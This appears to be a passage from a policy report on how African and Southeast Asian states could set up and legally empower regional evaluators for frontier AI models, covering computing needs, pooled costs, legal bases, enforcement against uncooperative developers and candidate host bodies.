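Rented cloud capacity is quicker to set up, and the evaluator pays only for the days it needs. But the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, either develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. An evaluator would want a contract that barred the provider's staff from accessing its data. It would also want written permission for hacking tests, which the provider could otherwise mistake for an attack on its systems.

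Developers of closed models almost never let the weights leave their own systems, so an evaluator has to send its prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to see the test. The European Commission has the power to have logging turned off, but a regional evaluator without that power would have to negotiate for the same protection. It can still keep the test environment and the scoring on its own machines.

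The facility needed for downloadable models is smaller than a typical supercomputer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each could hold the model, leaving some room for the working memory it needs.

Southeast Asia already has public machines on this scale. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre runs ASPIRE 2A+, which has 320 H100 chips, so two servers would be 5% of the system. Thailand's LANTA, which opened in 2022, has 704 of the older A100 chips.

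Africa has less computing capacity to draw on. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing opened its Lengau machine in 2016, and Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco opened Toubkal in 2021. Both rely mainly on ordinary processors, which suit weather models better than large language models. They could host simulated networks, but the AI chips would have to be bought, or rented from a commercial provider. One African provider, Cassava Technologies, announced in 2025 that it would install thousands of Nvidia chips in South Africa, and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

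None of these public machines was built for testing dangerous models. Many researchers share them, usually by submitting time-limited jobs to a queue. A cyber test can run for more than 40 hours and must not be able to reach other users' files, so an evaluator would need an isolated section of the machine and guaranteed time at short notice. Most regions could sensibly start with a few secure servers of their own for test material, use rented or borrowed chips for large open models, and test closed models on the developers' systems.

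### An illustrative cost model

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed yearly cost *F* for building tests and keeping a core team. Each state also spends *v* a year on its own work, such as interpreting the results. Working with other states adds a yearly coordination cost *c* per state for meetings, translation and secure communication. In total, *N* states pay *N*(*F* + *v*) if they work separately and *F* + *N*(*v* + *c*) if they work together, so sharing saves money when the second total is smaller.

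For illustration only, let *F* be $8 million, *v* $0.5 million and *c* $0.2 million. Eleven states, the number in ASEAN, would pay a total of $93.5 million separately and $15.7 million together.

Sharing saves (*N* − 1)*F* − *Nc*. The local cost *v* drops out because each state pays it either way. The saving disappears when the coordination cost *c* reaches *F*(*N* − 1)/*N*. For expensive work shared among these eleven states, that is about $7.3 million each, or 36 times the assumed figure.

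Sharing a cheap task can cost more than doing it separately. If the task is running an existing public test and *F* is only $0.2 million, eleven states pay a total of $7.7 million separately and $7.9 million together. They would do better to each run the test and exchange results by email.

The number of members matters most when there is no central office. In the figures above, each state deals with one secretariat, so its coordination cost stays the same as the group grows. Suppose instead that each state spends $0.2 million a year dealing with each of the other members. Each state would then spend $2 million a year on coordination in a group of 11, and $10.8 million in a group of 55, the size of the African Union. With these figures, sharing stops saving money at 40 members.

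| Illustrative case | Separately ($ million) | Together ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 states, one secretariat | 93.5 | 15.7 |
| 11 states, cheap task (*F* = 0.2) | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 11 states, each dealing with every other | 93.5 | 35.5 |
| 55 states, one secretariat | 467.5 | 46.5 |
| 55 states, each dealing with every other | 467.5 | 629.5 |

The model's assumptions favor pooling in two ways. First, one set of tests is assumed to suit every member, but states that need different tests would have to pay part of *F* again. Second, the shared evaluator is compared with eleven separate ones that would probably never exist. If only two of the eleven states would otherwise have built their own, separate spending would be $17 million and pooling would save only $1.3 million. The stronger argument for pooling would then be that nine more countries get test results, at an average cost of about $1.4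 million per member.

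## Giving a regional evaluator legal authority

A developer may refuse to cooperate with a regional evaluator, even one with enough money and staff. The evaluator can still test a model with downloadable weights, but it needs the company's consent or legal authority to get deeper access to a closed model. The AI Office has that authority because the EU can make laws that bind companies directly. The African Union and ASEAN cannot make such laws, although a few smaller groups of states can.

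### Where the AI Office's power comes from

The AI Act is an EU regulation. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation needs no further measures from the member states, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes. National parliaments do not have to approve a developer's duty to admit testers, so they cannot delay or weaken it.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which permits laws that bring national rules closer together to support the internal market. Twenty-seven different AI laws would make it hard to sell one model across Europe, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) puts the functioning of that market first among the Act's aims. The Office's authority over dangerous models therefore rests legally on the EU's power to regulate its market, and a region without common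 market law would need another legal basis.

Britain argued in 2012 that Article 114 allowed only general rules, not decisions about particular companies. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2014. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014), it held that lawmakers could provide for measures on a specific product or class of products and, if necessary, for individual measures concerning those products. An order to withdraw one AI model seems to fit that description.

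A company can ask the same court to review a fine, and the judges may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. If the company still does not pay, national authorities can collect the money under their own civil procedure. The Commission has no police or bailiffs. EU law works because national courts and officials routinely carry it out, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that coercive measures on national territory still involve national authorities.

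### Why the Office sits inside the Commission

The EU could have given this work to a separate agency, as it did with medicines and aviation safety, but a 1958 judgment made that legally awkward. The Commission's forerunner had let outside bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. In the passage that Patrin (2021) reproduces, the court accepted the delegation of "clearly defined executive powers", which judges can check against objective criteria, but not of wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy in place of the responsible institution.

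The court relaxed this rule in Britain's 2014 case. The EU had allowed its securities markets agency, ESMA, to restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to profit when the price falls. Britain argued that this power gave the agency too much political discretion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) upheld the power because the law limited it closely. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It had to consult the EU's body for systemic financial risk, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months.

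An agency could probably run AI evaluations under these rules. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) classes testing, auditing and requesting information as fairly technical tasks. Judging whether a company has done enough about a systemic risk is more subjective, and an agency doing so would be more open to legal challenge. The AI Act avoids this problem by defining references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, so the Commission delegates nothing to an outside body. This was also quicker than creating an agency. The EU's new anti-money-laundering agency, which will supervise 40 financial groups directly, needs about four years to become fully operational after its legal creation.

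The drawback is that the Commission is open to political pressure, because it also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the large developers are based. Bruegel illustrates the problem with a simple game. The EU gains *B* from enforcing its rules and loses a larger amount, *D*, if Washington retaliates with tariffs. If retaliation is certain, enforcing yields *B* − *D*, which is negative, and doing nothing yields zero, so the Commission backs down. If an independent agency has to enforce the law, the Commission cannot back down, and the threat achieves nothing. This assumes that Washington believes the agency is independent and would tire of a costly trade war. Even so, Bruegel would leave enforcement of the AI Act with the Commission for now, because the rules are still changing and the officials who enforce them can help to rewrite them. The Act requires an assessment in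 2029 of whether the EU needs an agency.

*Meroni* does not bind other regions, but its reasoning supports having technical staff run the tests and ministers decide whether to restrict a model. Ministers should also agree in advance when the evaluator will publish its findings. Small states are more vulnerable to trade threats than the EU, and a foreign government that wants a report suppressed has less to gain from pressuring a minister who cannot block it.

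### The African Union: decisions that bind states

The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, lets its Assembly of heads of state decide by a two-thirds majority (37 of 55 members) when consensus fails. The Assembly can establish new organs and delegate any of its powers to them, so it could create an evaluator without a new treaty. But the Assembly has no effective power over companies, so it could not delegate such a power to the evaluator.

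On paper, the African Union's Assembly has come close to claiming such authority. An older version of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* provides for regulations that apply in all member states and for directives that may address companies and individuals. Both become "automatically enforceable" 30 days after publication. But national authorities choose how to carry out a directive, and the sanctions for ignoring one apply only to states. The Assembly adopted new rules in 2021, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of the Assembly*. Rules of procedure are in any case a weak foundation for fining a foreign company, since the Constitutive Act provides for no such fines.

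The Assembly may impose a severe penalty on a disobedient member state by cutting its transport and communications links with other members. It is hard to imagine heads of state doing this because a government had not made a developer hand over a model. The Constitutive Act also provides for a Court of Justice, but the Assembly settles disputes about the Act's meaning until that court exists.

In a reform report for his fellow African Union leaders, *The Imperative to Strengthen Our Union*, Rwanda's president Paul Kagame (2017) wrote that the Assembly had adopted more than 1,500 resolutions, and that there was no easy way to find out how many its members had carried out. There was also no mechanism to enforce them. A 2008 protocol to merge the planned court with the existing human rights court still had too few ratifications to take effect. Kagame blamed the leaders more than the African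 Union Commission, which under the Constitutive Act is a secretariat and has none of the EU Commission's powers over companies.

The same report contains a more promising idea for an evaluator. Kagame wanted the African Union to offer common services that its members would value, such as neutral arbitration or a shared technical platform for data and analysis. A testing team would be one such service, and governments could use its results without anyone having to enforce a decision.

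### ASEAN: obligations that depend on national law

Article 5 of the ASEAN Charter requires members to take all necessary measures, including passing domestic laws, to meet their obligations. An ASEAN agreement on AI testing would therefore bind developers only through the national laws of its eleven members. Ewing-Chow and Tiwari (2015) expected problems with domestic implementation, either because governments lacked the political will or because their domestic laws did not match the Charter.

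The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (ASEAN, 2007) refers serious breaches to the ASEAN Summit, where the leaders, including the leader of the member in breach, decide by consensus. The Charter has no court and no procedure for fining or suspending a member. Governments in dispute can use mediation or arbitration, and unresolved cases also go to the Summit. The Charter's list of later instruments includes rules for referring unresolved disputes (2010) and non-compliance (2012) to the Summit.

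Members have been reluctant to use these procedures against one another. In 2008, the Philippines took its complaint about Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes to the World Trade Organization, although ASEAN had its own procedure for economic disputes. A disagreement about access to an AI model would be even less likely to reach an ASEAN tribunal, and the developer would not be a party to it.

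### Smaller groups that can make binding law

Some groups of developing countries already make law that applies directly in their member states. Three of them show how much the details matter.

| Body | Members | How it makes law | Who applies it to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEMOA, the West African Economic and Monetary Union | 8 | Ministers adopt regulations by a two-thirds majority | The UEMOA Commission in competition cases |
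| OHADA, the Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa | 17 | Ministers adopt "uniform acts" unanimously | National courts, with a common court above them |
| Andean Community | 4 | Member states' representatives adopt "decisions" | National authorities, and the General Secretariat in cross-border competition cases |

UEMOA resembles the EU most closely, because its founders borrowed heavily from the European treaties. Its regulations override national law, its Commission can fine companies, and its court in Ouagadougou can review the fines. Its treaty also allows ministers to harmonise national laws where the common market requires it. An AI regulation could probably be based on that provision, much as the AI Act is based on Article 114, though nobody has tested the argument in court.

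UEMOA's competition policy also shows the risk of centralising too much. In 2000 its court gave the Union exclusive power to legislate on anti-competitive practices, which left national authorities mostly helping with investigations. The UEMOA Commission had few staff for the work and has decided relatively few cases. If an AI regulation gave all testing to the same Commission, it might not have enough staff to do it.

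OHADA covers more countries, from Senegal to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its ministers can add subjects to its list by unanimous vote. It could require AI suppliers in every member state to disclose test results or accept an independent test. But it has no investigators of its own and leaves criminal penalties to each state. Its law works well for contracts and debts because one private party can sue another, but with a dangerous model, a lawsuit may not be possible until the harm has happened.

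Decisions of the Andean Community (Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) normally apply directly once they are published in its official gazette. The Community already legislates on patents, competition and telecommunications, so it could conceivably issue a decision on AI products. Most of the Andean court's work concerns patents and trademarks, which national offices handle every day under Andean law. A decision on AI would need similar national offices, and few of the region's governments have people who could staff them.

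English-speaking Africa has a partial equivalent in COMESA, a common market of 21 states that includes Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya. Its competition authority reviews mergers and can fine companies. None of these organisations has specific powers to demand access to a frontier model, so each would first have to adopt a new law.

### Four routes without directly applicable law

*A new treaty* could create an evaluator, require companies to admit it and set penalties. African states have been willing to write ambitious mandates, such as the 2009 constitution of the African Civil Aviation Commission, which tasks that body with "formulating and enforcing" rules that promote fair competition. But a treaty could easily take five to ten years, and the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine to enter into force. Even ratification may not be enough. In Nigeria, for example,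 a treaty becomes domestic law only when the National Assembly enacts it. Treaties usually fail because many governments sign, fewer ratify and fewer still pass the laws that would bind a company. A treaty among four or five willing states would be quicker, but they would need to include a market that developers cared about.

*Identical national statutes* can produce a similar result one country at a time. Each parliament would pass the same short law, requiring large developers to admit the regional evaluator and letting a national authority fine those that refused. The first countries might pass it in two or three years, without waiting for the rest. Five Eastern Caribbean states have combined a treaty with closely matching telecommunications laws, under which a shared body advises and national commissions issue the licences.

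Some constitutions restrict the transfer of public powers to a foreign body. A regional evaluator could get around this by having the national authority issue the final decisions, as the ECB did in Bulgaria before the country adopted the euro. Such schemes tend to become less uniform over time. One parliament might change the definition of a large developer, another might exempt a favoured investor, and a third might pass the law but never fund the authority. The evaluator then has to send several different requests for one test.

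*Contracts with developers* can be ready within months. ASEAN could sign one itself because its Charter gives it legal personality, as Ewing-Chow and Tiwari note. The contract should send disputes to arbitration, since courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce an arbitral award under a 1958 convention. A contract can go further than many statutes, for example by covering models before release. But it binds only developers that sign it, and a developer may refuse to renew it just when a worrying model arrives. Governments can gain leverage by putting the same testing clause in their purchasing contracts, so that a developer that refuses a test also loses sales to ministries and schools.

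*Voluntary recognition* is the quickest and weakest route. Governments would agree to consider the evaluator's reports when making decisions such as which models civil servants may use. The World Health Organization's prequalification programme for medicines works roughly this way. It does not license medicines, but UN agencies and many poorer countries rely on it when buying them, so manufacturers have a reason to submit to it. The AI equivalent would fail if governments ignored unwelcome reports or bought untested models, because developers would soon cooperate only when they expected a good result.

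A new evaluator could combine routes, beginning with recognition and contracts in its first year while two or three larger members prepared a common statute. Matching laws in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa would probably influence a developer more than a treaty among fifteen smaller markets. A treaty could come later, once governments knew which powers the evaluator needed.

### What happens when a developer refuses

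Suppose an American company with €20 billion in annual turnover sells a new model worldwide. An evaluator asks for two weeks of access to a version without cyber safeguards, and the company refuses.

**In the EU**, the Commission can turn the request into a formal decision. The decision must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and warn of the possible fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The company may ask for more time. If it still refuses, the Commission sends preliminary findings, and the company can reply in up to 50 pages. At the 3% cap, the fine could reach €600 million. The company could go to court, but this would not automatically suspend the decision. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission has five years after the refusal ends to impose the fine. Steps such as a new request for access restart this period,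 up to a limit of ten years, excluding any time in court.

Fining a company that refuses an evaluation would not produce a test result. The AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the company refused, but its article on fines sets no rate for them. The Commission's stronger threat is to keep the company's model off the market. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires a completed evaluation before the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk, but attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, which is difficult when the company is withholding the evidence. For an urgent ban, it would also need signs of serious danger, perhaps from incidents, leaked documents or tests of the public product.

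In the African Union, the evaluator could report the company's refusal to the Commission in Addis Ababa, which could put it before ministers or the Assembly. The Assembly normally meets early in the year, so a refusal in March might wait eleven months unless two-thirds of the members agreed to a special session. Even if the Assembly decided unanimously, it could only tell governments to act, and the company could keep selling in countries that did not. Effective pressure would come from individual states. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024, which suggests that an African country with a large market can act against an American technology company when it has a suitable law.

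In ASEAN, the evaluator would have even less legal authority. Ministers could issue a joint statement if no member objected, and each government would then look for a national law that fitted the case. Some governments have forceful laws. In 2022 Indonesia blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam because they had not registered with the government, and restored access after they moved to comply. Indonesia could put similar pressure on an AI developer if its law required testing. Laos would have the same right but far less bargaining power, and the company might withdraw its product there.

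In UEMOA, a developer that refused to provide its model for testing would face no legal consequence today, because the Union has no regulation on AI testing. If ministers adopted one, enforcement could start much as it does in Europe, with a binding request, a fine and an appeal to UEMOA's court. The treaty allows national authorities to collect fines from companies, but they would have little to seize from a developer with no office or bank account in the eight member states. UEMOA's combined economy is also only about 1% of the size of the EU's, so the developer might leave the market rather than lend out its model. UEMOA would do better to regulate the developer's customers. Its central bank regulates banks in all eight states and could tell them not to connect an untested model to their payment systems, even if the developer didn't answer the request.

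## Choosing an African host body

A regional evaluator needs a host body to employ its staff, sign its contracts and keep dangerous test material secure. No organisation yet does this for a group of African governments. The candidates range from the African Union's secretariat to a research group at the University of Cape Town. Candidates backed by many governments have done little technical work on AI safety, and the researchers who specialise in it have no mandate from governments.

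### What the continental strategy provides

African Union ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Most of its 15 action areas concern using AI for development, for example in farming, health care and public services, or building the skills, data and investment that this requires. One area covers technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems.

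The strategy also plans several new bodies. An advisory board would do research for member states and train policymakers. An ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to develop large AI systems with significant effects on African societies. An expert group would assess how AI affects peace and security. The closest thing to a regional evaluator is a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which would analyse risks to digital life, political systems and critical infrastructure. The African Union would "designate" this centre, so it could choose an existing organisation instead of founding a new one.

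None of these bodies has the job of testing frontier models. The evaluation tools discussed in the strategy are mainly impact assessments, which examine how an AI system affects people and may include consulting the communities concerned. An impact assessment might find that a ministry's software wrongly rejects many rural applicants for a benefit, but it would not show whether a frontier model could break into the ministry's network. The strategy lists red-teaming as one of several citizen-led efforts that governments could reward.

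The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, the African Union and its members were to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and train staff. They were also to create the advisory board and designate the centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. The review is a good time to add model testing, because governments will be revising the plan anyway.

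By late 2026 the African Union had completed at least one of these steps. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has appointed an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance. There is much less sign of the safety centre. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) links the new Cape Town hub to the strategy's principles but does not describe it as the African Union's designated centre. Evaluation still lacks a host, a team of evaluators, a budget, secure computers and agreements with developers.

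### Two proposals: an institute and a task force

In the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and 23 co-authors sorted the risks to Africa into the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They then reviewed African policies and used an existing survey, the Global Index on Responsible AI, to see what governments were doing about these risks.

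Between November 2021 and November 2023, the index's researchers looked in 41 African countries for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Only 11 countries (26.8%) had any of these, and only Kenya had all three.

Even this figure probably overstates how many countries could test a model. A country could qualify through the work of non-state groups alone, and the evidence for Kenya included a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy. The sample also left out 14 of the African Union's 55 members, so the share for the whole Union could have been anywhere from 20%, if none of those 14 were active, to 45%, if all of them were.

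The data are three years old, and a second edition of the index came out in July 2026. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5% of the index's AI governance indicators in Africa had no legal framework behind them. That figure measures legal frameworks, not safety work, so it doesn't show whether the 26.8% has risen. According to African Wireless Communications (2026), the new edition also found that many countries worldwide had adopted AI strategies and laws without the institutions to enforce them.

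Segun and colleagues recommend five measures:

- AI governance based on human rights, with particular attention to the most vulnerable people
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for threats such as deepfakes, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

The institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would also try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The white paper treats Africa's shortage of computing power as a serious obstacle to such evaluations, although it matters less for closed models, which run on the developer's machines. The forum would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African states. The plan does not specify where the institute would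 be housed, who would own it or how many people it would employ.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), a brief for the American think-tank Brookings, proposed a quicker route that starts with the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African states, set up the Council as an advisory body. The Council would first convene a working group of people who already study AI safety in Africa, then call for a permanent task force to check whether models used on the continent met the task force's safety standards. The brief suggests building on existing groups such as Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg.

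The main argument for a regional task force is speed. Recommended timelines for building national AI governance are 12 or 24 months, sometimes longer, and many countries do not have the experts to go faster. A regional team could work for all of them in the meantime. As countries trained their own evaluators, it would gradually become a forum where they shared methods.

Wiaterek and colleagues make a weaker case for the Council as host. They wrote before the Council had members or a public agenda, and already expected it to avoid positions that relied heavily on regulation. They also describe Africa as excluded from the international network of AI institutes, although Kenya has belonged to it since the start.

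The two proposals are not fully independent, because Wiaterek and Abungu worked on both. Rachel Adams, a co-author of the white paper, was a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy. She now leads the Cape Town hub with Jonathan Shock, another co-author. The agreement between the proposals is therefore only weak evidence of wide support. The overlap in people also suggests that two rival institutes would compete for the same few experts.

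When the white paper appeared in August 2025, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. No continental institute appears to have opened since, as the Cape Town hub, which launched that November, is a research programme. Omelo reports on another new centre in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. It aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments. The centre could become useful for ordinary business software, but testing frontier models would require a different kind of team.

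### The candidate hosts

The African Union Commission has the widest political reach, and the strategy already gives it a coordinating role. An evaluator inside the Commission could claim to work for all 55 members. But the Commission depends on governments to act, and an unwelcome finding about a model could easily become a diplomatic matter before anyone published it.

AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, is better suited to technical work. It has its own legal identity, so it could sign contracts and hire staff without a new treaty. For more than a decade it ran a programme that helped African countries align their medicines rules, according to *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* (2026), published by Germany's development agency, GIZ. None of the other candidates has a comparable record of getting national authorities to do technical work together.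 AUDA-NEPAD would still have to recruit AI evaluators and get a mandate to test models.

The Africa AI Council has good access to ministers. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025) lists seven ministers as members, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and eight independent members. The African Union Commission helped to select them. The Council's task is to make recommendations on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Under governance, iAfrica (2025) lists regulation, standards, policy and ethics, but not testing. The Council first met in person in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships to speed up the adoption of AI.

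The Council also has a conflict of interest. Its independent members include Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa and Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa, and both companies have a financial stake in frontier models. These executives may give sound advice on data centres or training, but they should neither help choose the models an evaluator tests nor see its results early. If the Council hosted an evaluator, it would need strict rules to prevent this, and other developers might still doubt that their secrets were safe.

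The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the candidate most clearly devoted to AI safety. The University of Cape Town runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, on a multi-year grant from British and Canadian government aid programmes. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes the hub's research, academic programmes and hands-on training. One major project works with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls. Few frontier laboratories would do this valuable work, but the report's section on the hub doesn't mention model testing.

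The centre has a team of 13, far fewer than Britain's AI Security Institute, and the team also produces the Global Index on Responsible AI and teaches several courses. The centre has worked with Google and Meta, so it too would need rules on conflicts of interest. A university can hire researchers and sign confidentiality agreements fairly easily, but it cannot commit governments to anything. A hub that depends on grants may also lose its staff when the grants end.

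The ACTS AI Institute belongs to the African Centre for Technology Studies, a research centre in Nairobi that has worked on technology policy since 1988. The institute could help governments interpret test results and draft rules. To host an evaluator, it would need a mandate from several states, secure facilities and engineers who can run tests, much as the Cape Town hub would.

A national government could also take the lead. Kenya is the obvious choice because it has a seat in the international network, where its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has represented it. A Kenyan testing team could join joint exercises and learn from more experienced institutes. In August 2025, however, Kenya still had no dedicated AI safety institute.

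Rwanda is an alternative. In June 2026 it approved a National AI Agency. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the agency as the country's first institution dedicated entirely to AI. Either country could act faster than a continental organisation, but the host's neighbours would depend on its choice of tests, and a change of government could end the arrangement.

| Candidate | Standing with governments | Relevant record | Main obstacle |
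|---|---|---|---|
| African Union Commission | Secretariat for 55 states | Continental AI strategy | Slow political decisions |
| AUDA-NEPAD | African Union agency with its own legal identity | Long medicines programme | No mandate to test AI |
| Africa AI Council | Advises an alliance of about 40 states | Policy coordination | Technology executives as members |
| African Hub, Cape Town | University project with no member states | Research on AI harms, training | Temporary grants, no mandate |
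| ACTS AI Institute | Part of a research centre | Technology policy | No mandate to test AI |
| Kenyan public body | Answers to one government | Kenya's seat in the international network | No dedicated institute in August 2025 |

### How long the African Medicines Agency took

The African Medicines Agency is a useful test of how quickly the African Union can build a technical body. The Union's Assembly adopted the agency's founding treaty on 11 February 2019, according to ENA's *AU Appoints Director-General for its Medicines Agency* (2025). Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’* notes that the treaty needed 15 ratifications before the agency could exist. Most of the later dates below come from the European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*.

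| Step | Date | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the treaty | February 2019 | – |
| Treaty enters into force | November 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Rwanda signs the agreement on a headquarters | June 2023 | 4 years 4 months |
| Headquarters opens in Kigali | November 2024 | 5 years 9 months |
| African Union appoints the first director-general | June 2025 | 6 years 4 months |
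| Agency starts operating | October 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| 33 of 55 states have ratified | July 2026 | 7 years 5 months |

Ratification took less than half of the time before the agency started operating. Once the treaty was in force, the African Union took almost four years to choose a headquarters, open it and install a director. An AI treaty could save time by naming the host city and setting a deadline for appointing the first director.

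After the first 15 governments ratified, the pace slowed to about four a year, with another 18 ratifying in a little under five years. At that rate the remaining 22 would finish in about 2032, though they may well be the most reluctant. Delese Mimi Darko, the agency's director-general, blames the delay more on the long approval process in parliaments and attorneys general's offices than on opposition to the idea. She also said some national regulators had feared losing their authority.

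Gaps in membership limit what the agency can do. South Africa, which has one of the continent's stronger medicines regulators, had not ratified by July 2026. Darko said the agency can really only build capacity in countries that have ratified (Adepoju, *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*, 2026). A country also has to join to benefit from a central approval in the normal way. In February 2026, when 31 states had ratified, Darko warned that having fewer than 35 would limit the agency's reach (ENA, *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty*, 2026).

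The comparison with AI is imperfect. The COVID-19 pandemic began a year after the Assembly adopted the medicines treaty, and it may have delayed parliaments but made the need for the agency more obvious. An AI evaluator might meet less resistance, because few African countries have an AI regulator that would fear losing power to it.

But that would also make the evaluator harder to staff. The medicines agency plans to rely first on the national regulators that the World Health Organization rates highest, and Darko says the continent's problem is coordination rather than a lack of expertise. In AI, expertise is scarce, so a new body could not simply borrow evaluators from its members.

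The agency's division of labour is worth copying. It concentrates on vaccines, complex products and products important to public health, and leaves ordinary antibiotics and paracetamol to national regulators. An AI evaluator could likewise concentrate on frontier models and the most severe risks, and let national authorities check the chatbots their ministries buy.

### Joint reviews came first

African regulators were reviewing medicines together long before the agency opened. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. They assessed applications jointly, and each country then made its own decision. Other southern African countries joined later.

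AUDA-NEPAD's medicines programme tried the same thing across the continent from November 2023 to October 2025. Technical committees assessed the quality, safety and effectiveness of 21 products. They listed 12 in a new continental register and rejected two, and the other seven were withdrawn. The European Medicines Agency paid for ten of the assessments and provided regulatory advice. National authorities can use the assessments to reach their own decisions faster, but a listing does not itself put a medicine on sale in any country.

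The pilot began 19 months before the agency had a director. By the time the agency opened, reviewers from different countries had already agreed on procedures and produced results. Starting with a pilot would also suit AI evaluation. A joint evaluation of one model would quickly show whether the participating governments could share sensitive findings and whether developers would cooperate with them.

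The seven withdrawals, a third of the products, are a reason for caution. Companies withdraw applications for many reasons, but an AI developer could withdraw from a test to avoid a bad result. Contracts should therefore allow the evaluator to announce that a developer has withdrawn.

### A treaty for 55 states or a smaller group first

If the African Union adopted a treaty on AI evaluation in February 2027 and then moved at the same pace as it did for medicines, the treaty would enter into force in November 2029. The evaluator would start work in October 2033, about three years after the continental strategy ends. Even if the process took half as long, several generations of frontier models would be released before the evaluator started work.

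A treaty could give the evaluator a secure legal status, regular contributions from its members and some protection against a host government that wanted to suppress a report. It would also give small states a formal role from the beginning. These benefits are worth having once a team is working, but they are a poor reason to put off hiring that team until a treaty is agreed.

A smaller group could begin with a memorandum between ministries, which usually does not need a parliamentary vote. That might suit South Africa, which has been slow to ratify the medicines treaty. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa would be a sensible core. Kenya has its seat in the international network, Nigeria has a large market, Rwanda has hosted continental bodies and South Africa has the Cape Town researchers. Officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda already discuss AI policy in the Africa-Asia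 AI Policymaker Network, for which the Global Center on AI Governance provides the secretariat.

One objection is that four relatively capable countries would be helping themselves first. None of them is in North Africa, and three of the four mainly use English in government. They would have a weak claim to speak for Chad or Tunisia, and developers might treat their evaluator as just another national institute. The group could reduce this problem by inviting a North African state and a mainly French-speaking one to join early. It should also send urgent warnings to all 55 African Union members, whether or not they belong to the group.

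For this first phase, a Kenyan public body would probably be the best host for the testing team, because it could use Kenya's membership of the international network directly. AUDA-NEPAD could coordinate the member states, and the Cape Town hub could train staff and study how AI harms people in Africa. One organisation would have to take responsibility for each finished evaluation, as the lead agency does in Europe's multinational medicines teams. If Kenya did not want to create a suitable body, Rwanda's new agency could host the team instead, though the group would then need Kenya's help to work with the network.

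The African Union could later designate this group's evaluator as the centre of excellence that the Union's strategy calls for. The 2027 review would be a natural time to do this, and it would formally link the evaluator to all 55 states without the need to wait for a treaty. The founding memorandum could also commit its members to propose a treaty once 15 states had joined, the same number that was needed to create the medicines agency.

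## Setting up shared testing under ASEAN's consensus rule

In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish a regional AI safety network, and Malaysia will host its secretariat. The network might eventually test AI models for the region, but it does not yet have a mandate to do so. Giving it one would require consensus among ASEAN's members, so any one government could block the proposal.

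### How an AI proposal moves through ASEAN

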